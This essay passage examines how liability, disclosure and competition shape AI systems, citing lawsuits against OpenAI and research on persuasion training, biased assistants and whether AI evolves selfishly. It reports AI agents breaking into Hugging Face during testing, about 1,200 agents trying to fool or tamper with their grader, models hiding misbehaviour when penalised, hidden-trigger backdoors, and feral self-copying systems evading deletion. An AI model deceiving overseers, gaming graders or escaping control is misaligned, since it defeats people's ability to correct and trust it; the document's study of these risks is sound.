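Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, can turn an external cost into one that affects a buyer's choice. Suppose the letting agency had to pay €600 to every suitable tenant it wrongly rejected. Quick would then be worth €10 per application to the agency and Careful €24, so the agency would choose Careful even if it did not care about applicants.

But rejected applicants rarely know why an agency turned them down, and few would sue. If only one in ten wrongly rejected tenants received compensation, Quick would be worth €37 to the agency and Careful €29.40, so the agency would still choose Quick. It would switch only if at least 42 per cent of them received the €600, or if the one in ten who succeeded received more than €2,500 each. When few victims sue, governments can partly make up for it by seeking penalties themselves.

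Disclosure can expose hidden faults. If sellers can prove quality cheaply, the best have a reason to publish their results. Buyers will then suspect the sellers who stay silent, which gives the next best a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst have a reason not to. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that this process often stops early because sellers publish favourable figures and withhold the rest. Mandatory disclosure can work better. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades, customers moved to the cleaner ones. But published ratings also led some health care providers to avoid high-risk patients, who might have lowered their scores.

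An independent audit makes such selective reporting harder, provided it measures the right thing. An auditor who checked the care-management program against costs would have missed its bias, and one who checked lenders one at a time would miss a gap that appears only across the whole market.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

A current test of liability began on 14 October 2026, when the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The states say in their complaints that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice,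 encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide.

These cases are largely about hidden faults. If the states are right, some parents let their children use ChatGPT because they believed assurances they had no way to check. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Arizona also accuses OpenAI of hiding its use of sycophancy and human-like behaviour to make users dependent. The states want financial penalties, data deletion, and court orders that could stop advanced testing until OpenAI adds certain safeguards.

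Florida's attorney general, who sued in June, claims that OpenAI's $852 billion valuation "has not been earned" and attributes the company's rise to deceit and the exploitation of users, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Sued by Florida AG Over Alleged Exploitation of ChatGPT Users*. But a court could find that OpenAI deceived its users without establishing how much of its growth resulted from the deceit.

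Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The effect on OpenAI would depend on how the court counted violations. A thousand would cost the company at most $10 million, about 0.001 per cent of its valuation, while a million could cost it $10 billion.

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is more concerned with harm to people other than customers. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. The agents ran on experimental models, so customers could not have prevented the attack by choosing a different product. Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered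 changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that California wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state considers dangerous.

Investigations can also reveal what buyers could not find out for themselves. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general says the company still refuses to provide details of all the incidents.

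The states have yet to prove their claims. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and strengthened its safeguards since the July attack. It also argues that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. If that is true, penalties for OpenAI alone could send users to rivals that are no safer. But a successful lawsuit would also show those rivals that they could be sued too.

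The type of legal claim also matters. A company accused of falsely calling its product safe can make the product safer, or it can simply stop calling it safe, which would make its marketing more honest but would not reduce the harm. Claims of negligence or dangerous design, which some of the states have added, put more pressure on the company to change the product itself.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

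A common objection to such rules is that they favour large, established companies. Suppose every AI assistant needs a €2 million audit. For a company with 100 million users, this is 2 cents per user. For a new company with 100,000 users, it is €20 per user, which may be enough to keep a safer product off the market. The leader's market share would then be even weaker evidence of merit.

Large companies sometimes support rules for their whole industry. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to an $18 billion settlement over child safety and then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, Levy reports. OpenAI has responded to the states by calling for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry". Both companies may want to burden smaller rivals, but they could also have a fair complaint, because a company that pays for safeguards will lose business if its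 competitors don't have to. For the same reason, developers have made some of their own safety policies depend on what rivals do.

Having no rules can also protect incumbents. Buyers who can't judge quality may rely on a familiar name, and a new company with a better product has no way to prove that it's better. A trusted audit would give the company a way to do so. Governments could keep the cost of audits from shutting out small companies by charging according to size or by paying for the audits themselves.

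The case of the Epic model suggests that a rule's incentives matter as much as its cost. The guidelines encouraged hospitals to screen for sepsis, but a hospital could follow them with a tool it had never tested. This probably favoured the company that already supplied the hospital's records software. If hospitals had also had to publish how often their alerts were right and how many cases the alerts missed, a more accurate rival would have had a better chance of replacing Epic's model.

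## Whether competition makes AI systems serve people better

A company that is losing customers may retrain its AI model to win them back. In the Price equation, retraining belongs to the within-system term because it changes the product itself. Competition can therefore make AI systems better or worse even if nobody switches between them.

In one experiment, training language models to win over an audience usually made them less truthful. But a mathematical argument shows that competition between biased assistants can give users advice as good as an unbiased assistant's. Other work shows that a more accurate system can leave users worse off. These results differ mainly because they depend on different assumptions about what users know and which systems they can choose.

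### Training a model to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models worked from real Amazon product descriptions, biographies of US congressional candidates and news articles, and were told to stick to the facts.

For each document, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 imaginary people with different life stories, who each commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

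Each trained model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new documents. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether the messages contained false claims. These are the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
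| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, it gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour also became slightly more common. Populist language rose from 23 to 25 per cent of Llama's campaign statements and from 27 to 30 per cent of Qwen's. El and Zou consider populist language a fault because it oversimplifies issues and sets groups against each other, but some voters would disagree.

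El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from versions of Llama trained in different ways. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 percentage points and its false claims by 5.7 per cent. Text feedback raised its win rate by 5.9 points and its false claims by 14.0 per cent, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches.

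That is about three more false pitches in a thousand, a difference too small to be sure of. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times, and its figure for the untrained Llama varied from 1.8 to 2.5 per cent. The increase is much clearer for Qwen's social media posts, where GPT-4o found false claims in 1.6 to 1.8 per cent of posts before training and 4.7 to 4.9 per cent after.

Even there, lying can explain only a small part of the model's success. False claims appeared in an extra 3.1 per cent of posts. If each of those posts had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, the win rate would have risen by about 1.6 points, but it rose by 7.5. In Llama's sales pitches, extra false claims could account for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed a great many false claims, the audience was mostly responding to something else, such as style, so a company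 could probably remove the lies and keep most of the extra sales.

### Would real customers punish the lies?

Simulated audiences seem to predict fairly well which pitches people like. When El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches, they preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), almost the same share as in the simulation. But these people did not buy or use the products, so they could not find out, for example, that a watch case described as silicone was made of something else. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more than the simulated ones and penalize fabricated claims.

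The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the life stories with basic facts such as age, education and income, the trained models still won more contests. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. But false claims in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6 per cent. There is therefore stronger evidence that training for approval encourages misrepresentation in sales than that it encourages every kind of harm.

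A truthful competitor would do better if some customers could check claims. Suppose a false pitch beats an honest one 60 per cent of the time among buyers who can't check, and never among buyers who can. If one buyer in ten can check, the false pitch still wins 0.9 × 60 = 54 per cent of the time. If one in five can, it wins only 48 per cent, so a seller does better by telling the truth. An honest seller would have a reason to make checking easier, for instance by printing the manufacturer's specifications beside the pitch.

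Penalties could have a similar effect. If each sale earns €20, raising the chance of a sale from 50 to 60 per cent is worth €2 per pitch. A €200 fine would cancel this gain if regulators caught one false pitch in a hundred. Companies that supply AI models can also set limits. OpenAI's service rejected the election material El and Zou tried to use to train GPT-4o-mini, but they met no similar barrier for sales or social media.

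Buyers may increasingly send AI agents to shop for them, and El and Zou point out that a simulated audience would then closely resemble the real one. An agent could easily compare every pitch with the specifications. But it could also be persuaded by the same style of writing that persuades GPT-4o-mini, and a seller could practise on it thousands of times before making an offer.

These lies could also arise without competition, because a seller with no rivals still earns more from a persuasive pitch if customers might otherwise buy nothing. Rivals add to the pressure to lie, because an honest seller may lose customers to a dishonest one.

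### When opposite biases cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show how competition can protect users even if every provider is biased. Their main condition is that some mix of the providers' interests comes close to the user's:

User's interests ≈ *w*₁ × provider 1's interests + *w*₂ × provider 2's interests + … + a constant

The weights *w* can't be negative, and they add up to 1. The error ε is the largest gap between the two sides for any action the user might take in any situation.

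Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses AI assistants built or sponsored by drug companies. Suppose half of the doctor's patients need drug A and half need drug B, and the doctor can't tell which without an assistant. The right drug is worth 10 points to a patient, and the wrong one is worth nothing. The makers of A and B each offer an assistant. Both value the patient's benefit as the doctor does, but each also gains 12 points whenever the doctor prescribes its drug, whichever assistant recommended it.

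| What the doctor prescribes | Average benefit to patients | Payoff to maker of A | Payoff to maker of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5 | 5 + 12 = 17 | 5 |
| Always B | 5 | 5 | 5 + 12 = 17 |
| The right drug for each patient | 10 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 + 6 = 16 |

Each company would most like the doctor to prescribe only its own drug. But if the doctor uses an assistant that always recommends A, the maker of B gets only 5 points. It can raise this to 16 by offering an assistant that gives honest advice, because the doctor will switch to the better assistant. The maker of A can't win the doctor back with biased advice, so the doctor ends up prescribing the right drugs.

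The condition holds exactly here. One company or the other always gets the 12 points, so an equal mix of their interests is the patient's benefit plus 6, and their payoffs add up to twice the patient's benefit plus 12. If patients get less than 10 points, the total is less than 32, so at least one company gets less than the 16 it could get by offering honest advice.

Collina and colleagues prove this for any number of providers when a user tests them all and picks the best. In every equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the user does almost as well as with a single perfectly aligned assistant, losing at most 2ε. If the user's outcomes range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1. The same guarantee holds for a user who consults all the providers at once, as long as a perfectly aligned assistant could have taught that user the best action.

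### When providers share a bias

Now suppose that half of the patients need a drug and half need exercise, and both companies gain 12 points whenever the doctor prescribes the drug, perhaps because they own it jointly. If the doctor always prescribes the drug, patients get 5 points on average and each company gets 5 + 12 = 17. With honest advice, patients would get 10 on average and each company would get 10 + 6 = 16.

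Either company could win the doctor by being honest, but it would lose a point, so both keep recommending the drug. Adding ten more companies with the same interest would not help, because every mix of their interests would still include the full 12 points for prescribing the drug.

This example assumes that companies care what the doctor prescribes but not whose assistant the doctor uses. If the company whose assistant the doctor isn't using could earn more than 1 point from a subscription, it would have a reason to offer honest advice. Competition for customers can therefore overcome a shared bias if customers can recognize better advice and the bias isn't too profitable.

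Opposite biases don't help unless providers also respond to each other. In another example from Collina and colleagues, a judge hears from a prosecutor who always prefers conviction and a defence lawyer who always prefers acquittal. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and each adviser chooses a strategy as if the judge would hear nobody else.

The prosecutor reveals nothing, since a judge with no other information would convict everyone. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, but also half of the guilty ones. A defendant called innocent is therefore equally likely to be innocent or guilty, and the judge acquits. The judge is right about all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones, which is two thirds of all cases, the same share as if the judge had convicted everyone.

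### How realistic is the guarantee?

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixing AI models brings them closer to what people want. They had 100 versions of one model, each with differently worded instructions, rate films. Measured against average human ratings, the best weighted mix had a mean squared error 71 per cent lower than the best single version. On 1,000 moral questions the error was 52 per cent lower, but there the same model's answers under the original instructions stood in for human answers. Mixes of nine language models also came closer to individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys than the best single model.

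The guarantee requires only that the right weights exist, so the user doesn't have to know them. But rewording a model's instructions produces small, varied errors, which may cancel out more easily than commercial interests do. Companies that all sell advertising, for example, may share a bias towards keeping people online.

It can take many models to cancel out even random errors. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough if each model is right on average and errs independently. For a decision with ten options and ten possible situations, 415 models would be enough to be 95 per cent sure that their simple average came within 0.1 of the user's interests. Fewer may be enough in practice, but models trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes.

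The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions about behaviour. Providers must fix their assistants' behaviour in advance, and the user must know how each assistant behaves, draw the correct conclusions from what it says and choose the best action. The providers must have reached an equilibrium, which can be hard to compute. Collina and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for users who honestly report their beliefs and usually, but not always, choose the best action. This guarantee also requires, roughly, that the user and the assistants have overlapping information.

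In small simulations with up to six providers, users always did at least as well as the theory guaranteed. Most gained substantially when a second provider joined the first. But the simulated users could work out exactly how good each provider was, which real users often can't.

### When better predictions lead to more mistakes

Competition can also help users by giving them different systems to choose from. But improvements in accuracy can reduce this variety, as Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) show in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*.

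Suppose three apps each recommend either a comedy or a drama. Sixty per cent of users want a comedy and 40 per cent want a drama, but the apps can't tell who wants which. A single app would do best to recommend comedies to everyone, and it would be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

With three apps, users can choose whichever one recommends what they want. If all three recommend comedies, each gets a third of the users. An app that recommends dramas instead will get the 40 per cent of users who want dramas. So one app switches to dramas, and every user can find a suitable recommendation.

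The apps then get better data, which divides users into two equal groups. In one, 60 per cent want dramas, and in the other, 80 per cent want comedies. A single app would now be wrong only 30 per cent of the time. But with three apps, all of them recommend comedies to the second group, because each then attracts a third of it, while an app that switched to dramas would attract only 20 per cent. The people in that group who want dramas, a tenth of all users, no longer get a suitable recommendation from any app.

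Better data has raised the error rate from zero to 10 per cent. Users are still better off than with a single app, which would be wrong 30 per cent of the time even with the new data. The harm comes from how competing apps use the new data, so restricting competition would not solve the problem.

In this model, at least one app serves a minority that makes up more than 1/*m* of its group, where *m* is the number of apps. With six apps, one would gain by recommending dramas to the comedy-loving group, because the 20 per cent who prefer dramas make up more than a sixth of it, and the error rate would return to zero. With only two equally well-known apps, no app gains by serving a minority, so better data always helps.

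Suppose one of two apps is better known, and users choose it 80 per cent of the time when both suit them equally well. The lesser-known app then gets only a fifth of users by copying its rival, so it has a reason to serve any minority larger than that. If 30 per cent of users want dramas, Jagadeesan and colleagues' formula gives an error rate of about 14 per cent. If better data shrinks the minority to 19 per cent of every group, the lesser-known app copies the famous one and the error rate rises to 19 per cent. One app's head start can therefore push a smaller rival to serve customers the better-known app neglects, but only if there are enough of them.

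Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated competing programs that sorted photographs using image features from five existing neural networks. Again, better features did not always lead to fewer mistakes for users.

All of this depends on whether users can recognize the answer that suits them. People usually know whether they want a comedy, but they may not know which of three diagnoses is correct. If they chose among diagnoses at random, a provider would gain nothing by serving a minority. If every provider then gave the most likely answer, the same improvement in data would reduce the error rate from 40 to 30 per cent.

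### When a better model drives out variety

Many people use AI through a website or app that chooses the model for them. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) study platforms that compete for users by choosing models from a shared pool. Their main example shows how adding a model with the highest average quality can make users worse off.

Suppose half of the users want portraits and half want diagrams. Each website can offer one of three image generators, which have these quality scores.

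| Generator | Portraits | Diagrams | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| Hazel | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| Juniper | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

A website's payoff is its share of users multiplied by the quality they get. At first only Fir and Hazel exist. One website offers Fir and attracts everyone who wants portraits, for a payoff of 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. The other offers Hazel and attracts everyone who wants diagrams, for a payoff of 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. Neither website would gain by switching, and users get an average quality of 0.85.

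When Juniper arrives, the website with Fir switches to it and gets a payoff of 0.455. The website with Hazel could keep its diagram users and its payoff of 0.40, but if it also offers Juniper, it gets half of all users at an average quality of 0.84, for a payoff of 0.42. Both websites therefore offer Juniper, and average quality falls from 0.85 to 0.84. Quality rises by 0.01 for people who want portraits and falls by 0.03 for people who want diagrams. If one website had kept Hazel, average quality would have risen to 0.855.

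The second website switches from Hazel to Juniper because its payoff depends on quality as well as on the number of users. It has half of the users whether or not it switches, but Juniper's portraits raise their average satisfaction. If the website earned the same amount from every user, it would have no reason to switch.

A third website would solve the problem in this example. If all three offered Juniper, each would get 0.28. One of them could get 0.40 by offering Hazel to everyone who wants diagrams, and the other two would have no reason to follow. Average quality would then be 0.855, the highest possible with these generators.

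Wei and colleagues argue that an extra platform can also make users worse off, but the figures in their example are inconsistent. They report that average quality falls from about 0.215 to 0.210 when a third platform joins and the platforms keep changing models without settling. At one stage of this cycle, users can choose either of the models they had before or a third one. By their definition, quality at that stage can't be lower than before the third platform joined, yet they put it at 0.200. An extra platform can do harm only if the existing ones respond by dropping models that users need.

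In an experiment with five image generators and six groups of simulated users, adding platforms improved the quality users got, though never to the highest possible level. Adding generators increased variety only when the new ones were different enough. Adding a strong generator that closely resembled the leader made the platforms more alike.

Wei and colleagues also trained new generators specifically to win platforms' business. One took over the market and improved the quality users got. Another, trained on more of the pictures that valuable groups of users preferred, lowered that quality. So even in this simplified market, platforms adopting a model did not show that users were better off with it.

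### What decides the direction

The four studies assume different kinds of users and providers.

| Study | What users can judge | What providers gain from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Which message they prefer, but not whether it is true | Being preferred | False claims usually increase |
| Collina and colleagues | How useful each provider's advice is | What the user does | Advice is nearly as good as from an aligned assistant if biases cancel |
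| Jagadeesan and colleagues | Which answer suits them | Having more users | Better predictions can lead to more mistakes |
| Wei and colleagues | How good each platform is for them | Having more users and pleasing them more | A better model can lower average quality |

Users' ability to check claims matters most for honesty. The maker of drug B offered honest advice only because the doctor would recognize it and switch. If the doctor couldn't tell it from biased advice, the company would gain nothing by offering it. People had this problem in the lemons experiment described earlier, where those who saw only the systems' names chose good ones no more often than they would have by chance.

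Having many providers helps only if they differ in useful ways. The doctor needs providers whose biases point in different directions. People who want dramas or diagrams need some providers to be good at things that others neglect, as when Ginart and colleagues' competing programs specialized in different groups of users. Six film apps or three design websites were enough to protect the minorities in these examples, but twelve assistants trained to earn the same thumbs-up ratings could all flatter their users.

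Switching also has to be easy. Suppose that changing assistants takes time and trouble worth 3 points per patient to the doctor. The maker of A can then recommend A to 60 per cent of the patients who need B, which raises its own payoff from 16 to 16.6. Its advice is then worth 7 points to the doctor instead of 10, but it does not lose the doctor to an honest rival. Default settings and hard-to-cancel subscriptions can protect biased advice in the same way.

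But easy switching can make things worse when users can't check what they are told. If customers leave for whichever assistant sounds most convincing, an honest company loses them sooner. A rule that made it easier to change assistants would therefore be more likely to improve their code, which programmers can run, than their medical advice, which most patients can't test.

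## Whether AI systems are bred by people or evolve on their own terms

In the markets described so far, people and companies usually decide which AI systems continue, even if they decide badly. AI systems that could copy themselves or choose their own successors would take over part of that decision. Researchers disagree about which traits would then spread. If selection favoured systems that served themselves at people's expense, success would be evidence against a system's merit.

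### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between countries will select among AI systems and weaken the safety measures that get in its way. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

He defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke then lives in the animal's liver. The fluke doesn't plan this, but flukes that had this effect on ants left more offspring.

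Hendrycks expects something similar when companies give AI agents different rules. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that a law-abiding agent can, and more. Suppose both kinds earn €100 a month per copy from lawful work. The first kind also makes €10 illegally, with a 5 per cent risk of a €100 fine, so it earns €105 on average. If both kinds start equally common and their owners spend all the earnings on new copies, the lawbreakers will be about 11 times as common after 50 months. But a fine of more than €200 would give the law-abiding agents the advantage, so whether selfishness is an advantage depends on what people detect and punish.

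Biologists know several ways helpful behaviour can evolve, but Hendrycks doubts that they would protect people. Animals return favours while each side has something to offer, and people may have little to offer AI systems far more capable than they are. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would resemble one another more than they resemble us. Cooperative groups can outcompete other groups, but a group of only AI systems might do better than one that included people. AI systems might also reason their way to morality. That would make people safe only if moral truths exist, acting on them is good for people, and the systems choose to act on them.

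Developers could try to select against selfish traits, but Hendrycks thinks competition limits their freedom to do so. A company that insists on a cautious system may lose business to one that doesn't, and customers who have come to depend on a system can't easily remove it. He points out that engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas today's systems learn for themselves in ways their developers only partly understand. This shows that developers have traded a safety property for performance, but not that AI systems have become more selfish.

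His definition is also so broad that selfishness need not be a fault. An AI system counts as selfish if it takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed, so a cheap and accurate translation program that put translators out of work would qualify even if it did far more good than harm. The argument is a reason to distrust successful systems only when the trait that helps them spread is itself harmful, such as a tendency to deceive their owners or make themselves hard to switch off.

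The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, asked why Hendrycks had drawn such an extreme conclusion without a mathematical model, though biology and economics have many. Cowen wanted a model which assumes that, at least early on, people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. It would also assume that people can use contracts like those economists study for workers whose effort an employer can't observe. If AI agents are indifferent to risk, paying them by results might work as well as watching them. If they did no useful work, people might stop investing in them, and they would stop spreading.

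Both assumptions make harmful selfishness less likely to succeed while people control the money. But an AI system can please people without benefiting them. The flattering version of GPT-4o pleased the users who tested it, and it would have done well in Cowen's model too.

### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of "natural selection". The broad sense, defined by Lewontin's conditions, includes breeding. But his prediction that AI systems will be selfish comes from the narrower sense, blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from having puppies, so ruthless competition among these dogs favoured the opposite of selfishness.

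Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated so far, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

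They also don't think competition between companies must make a technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in many more ways, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. They reply that breeders did not understand genetics either, yet could still select for the traits they wanted, though their new potato varieties sometimes turned out to be poisonous. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because breeders can learn from a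 poisonous potato, but some failures of advanced AI could be too large to learn from.

Domestication also doesn't make a system safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Domestication does imply that a system's success reflects the wishes of whoever is selecting. A weapon that spreads among armies is probably good at its task, but its spread is weak evidence about whether it is good for everyone it affects.

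Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion by contrasting living things with language models. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, and natural selection has given it a drive to do so. A language model produces answers for other people and takes its goals from their prompts. Heylighen argues that it therefore has no motive of its own to preserve itself, dominate others or compete for resources. If so, a language model continues to exist only because people find it useful enough to keep running.

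This is a good reason not to assume that a language model wants to survive. But Hendrycks's argument is about behaviour, not motives. A system with no desire to survive can still outlast a better one if it is too deeply embedded in a company to remove. The company first bought it because it was useful, but that may not be why the company still uses it.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people control reproduction and set the criteria for success. In an "ecosystem" scenario, success depends on an open environment that nobody controls. An early example of the second is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone selecting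 for them.

Müller and his co-authors think some AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version of it, and tests the result. As the agents get better at coding, they also get better at improving themselves. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have successors.

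The two sides also disagree about whether breeding AI will leave people in control. Farmers selected animals for traits that did not help the animals escape, such as the taste of their milk. Developers select AI systems for intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports that the researchers expect this to make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

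Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample, since they have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program has no information about the people who might replace it. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful. A system like that could work out what the people selecting it want and behave accordingly until they release it.

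They reply that a system would have to be somewhat selfish before it had a reason to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair objection to a purely Darwinian explanation. But a harmful goal could come from something else, such as a badly designed reward in training, and deception could then keep selectors from removing it.

Müller and his co-authors also point out that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and alter an open model, and a platform may favour systems that hold users' attention even if the original developer selected for good behaviour. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs for different purposes. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in one dangerous direction. If a company breeds an addictive assistant, he blames the company's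 desire for profit, as he would with cigarettes, and not blind evolution.

He is right that this is not blind selection, but the distinction does little to protect someone choosing an assistant. The addictive assistant becomes popular either way, and its popularity is poor evidence that it benefits its users.

The most serious problem for breeders is that they can select only on what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that people can act "only on external and visible characters". Müller and his co-authors say that AI systems that behave badly only when a hidden trigger is present already "undermine selectors' ability to tell which systems are safe". Boudry thinks most apparent deception comes from language models continuing the kind of story a prompt suggests. He adds that companies retrain models that deceive people, so deception reduces a model's chances of having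 successors.

However, retraining can also lead AI models to hide misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an experiment in which this happened when developers put strong pressure on models by penalizing misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Lo and Zhao also describe the OpenAI test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. In that test, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. People had set the criteria in both cases, but a high score did not show that the AI systems had met them in the way people intended.

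Boudry published a shorter version of his criticisms in the same journal. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle supports taking precautions now, but it isn't evidence that dangerous evolution is close.

The two sides hold similar views on policy. Boudry agrees that self-replicating AI agents in the wild should probably be illegal, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that Müller and his co-authors accept that breeder-like control would make a catastrophe less likely.

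### When AI systems escape control

Boudry and Friederich say that an AI system would "go feral" if it began to copy itself without human supervision. Breaking out of a test would not by itself meet this standard, because people may still control which systems have successors. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour dangerous traits if feral copies varied and competed.

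Attempts to remove such systems could make the survivors harder to remove, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that 1,000 unauthorized copies are running and 10 of them are good at hiding. A security program deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 20 per cent of the hidden ones. About 10 ordinary copies and 8 hidden ones remain, so the hidden share has risen from 1 per cent to 45 per cent. If the survivors all multiply at the same rate, a second sweep raises it to 98 per cent. A copy that remains after both sweeps is therefore very likely to be good at hiding, but its survival is not evidence that it benefits anyone.

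Boudry expects an arms race rather than a disaster. Computer viruses have competed with security software for decades without causing a catastrophe, and well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down feral ones. This is plausible if the defenders remain at least as capable as their targets and can act before the targets do much damage. Computer viruses can't redesign themselves as a capable AI agent might, so their history is only a partial guide.

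### A model in which helping people can pay

Lo and Zhao provide the kind of mathematical model that Cowen asked for. It describes lineages, each a group of copies of an AI system with the same design and computing infrastructure. A copy can take an aligned action, which provides a service to people but uses some of the resources that would otherwise go into making new copies, or a self-directed action, which uses all its resources to make copies. As in Brennan, Lo and Zhao's work on sandboxes, a lineage can contain a mixture of both.

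An aligned lineage of AI systems can lose share to its competitors even when its copies make people richer. If people spend the money on more AI, every lineage can benefit, including those that did nothing to help. Suppose two lineages start out equal, and one gives up 10 per cent of its growth to help people, which makes both grow 20 per cent faster. The helpful lineage grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 per generation, and the other by 1.2. After ten generations, the helpful lineage has fallen from half of the total to about a quarter, although its help made both larger.

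Alignment spreads only if people give aligned copies an advantage that they don't give the others. In the model, people do this after a shock, such as a software fault or a power failure, that hits every copy in a lineage at once. They restore some of the copies and are more likely to restore the aligned ones. Helping people therefore puts a copy at a slight disadvantage in ordinary times but makes it more likely to be restored after a shock.

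Suppose that alignment reduces growth by 10 per cent, that one shock occurs in 20 generations, and that after the shock people restore every aligned copy and no others. A lineage with no aligned copies dies out. A lineage in which half of the copies are aligned ends up nearly 40 per cent larger than one in which all of them are, because it grows faster in the other 19 generations. It is also nearly 40 per cent larger than one in which only a fifth are aligned, because more of it survives the shock.

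If people help only by restoring copies after shocks, the share of aligned copies that selection favours is:

Aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1)

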